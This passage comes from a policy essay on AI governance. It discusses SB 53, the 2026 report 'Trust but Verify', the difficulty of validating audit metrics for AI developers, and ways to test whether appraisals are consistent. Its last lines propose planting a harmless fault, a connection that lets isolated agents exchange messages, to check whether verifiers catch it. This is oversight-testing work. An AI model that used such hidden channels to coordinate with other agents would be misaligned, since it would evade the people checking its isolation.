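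*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, focuses more on making existing law work. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and says that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This aim is modest but realistic for a law that neither sets safety standards nor requires audits.

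None of the measures an appraiser might use appears to have been validated for AI developers. An auditor can confirm that a company repeated 96 tests or took nine days to trace an attack, but nobody has shown that companies with better figures go on to cause less severe harm. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software, where the FCA found that some working practices are associated with fewer incidents, though the cause is unclear.

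There are also very few developers to compare. With the six companies that signed the Accord, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual significance test, twice the threshold for the FCA's sample. Catastrophes are too rare to use for comparing developers at all.

Regulators could still test whether an appraisal gives consistent results. ARI's second phase would have the government and a private verifier examine the same developer for the same risk. If they disagreed in ten cases out of 30, their verdicts would be too unreliable to justify a lighter review for any developer. Agreement would be less conclusive, since both might overlook the same danger. Planting a harmless fault, like the one suggested for staged releases, would also help. The fault could be a connection that lets isolated agents exchange messages.
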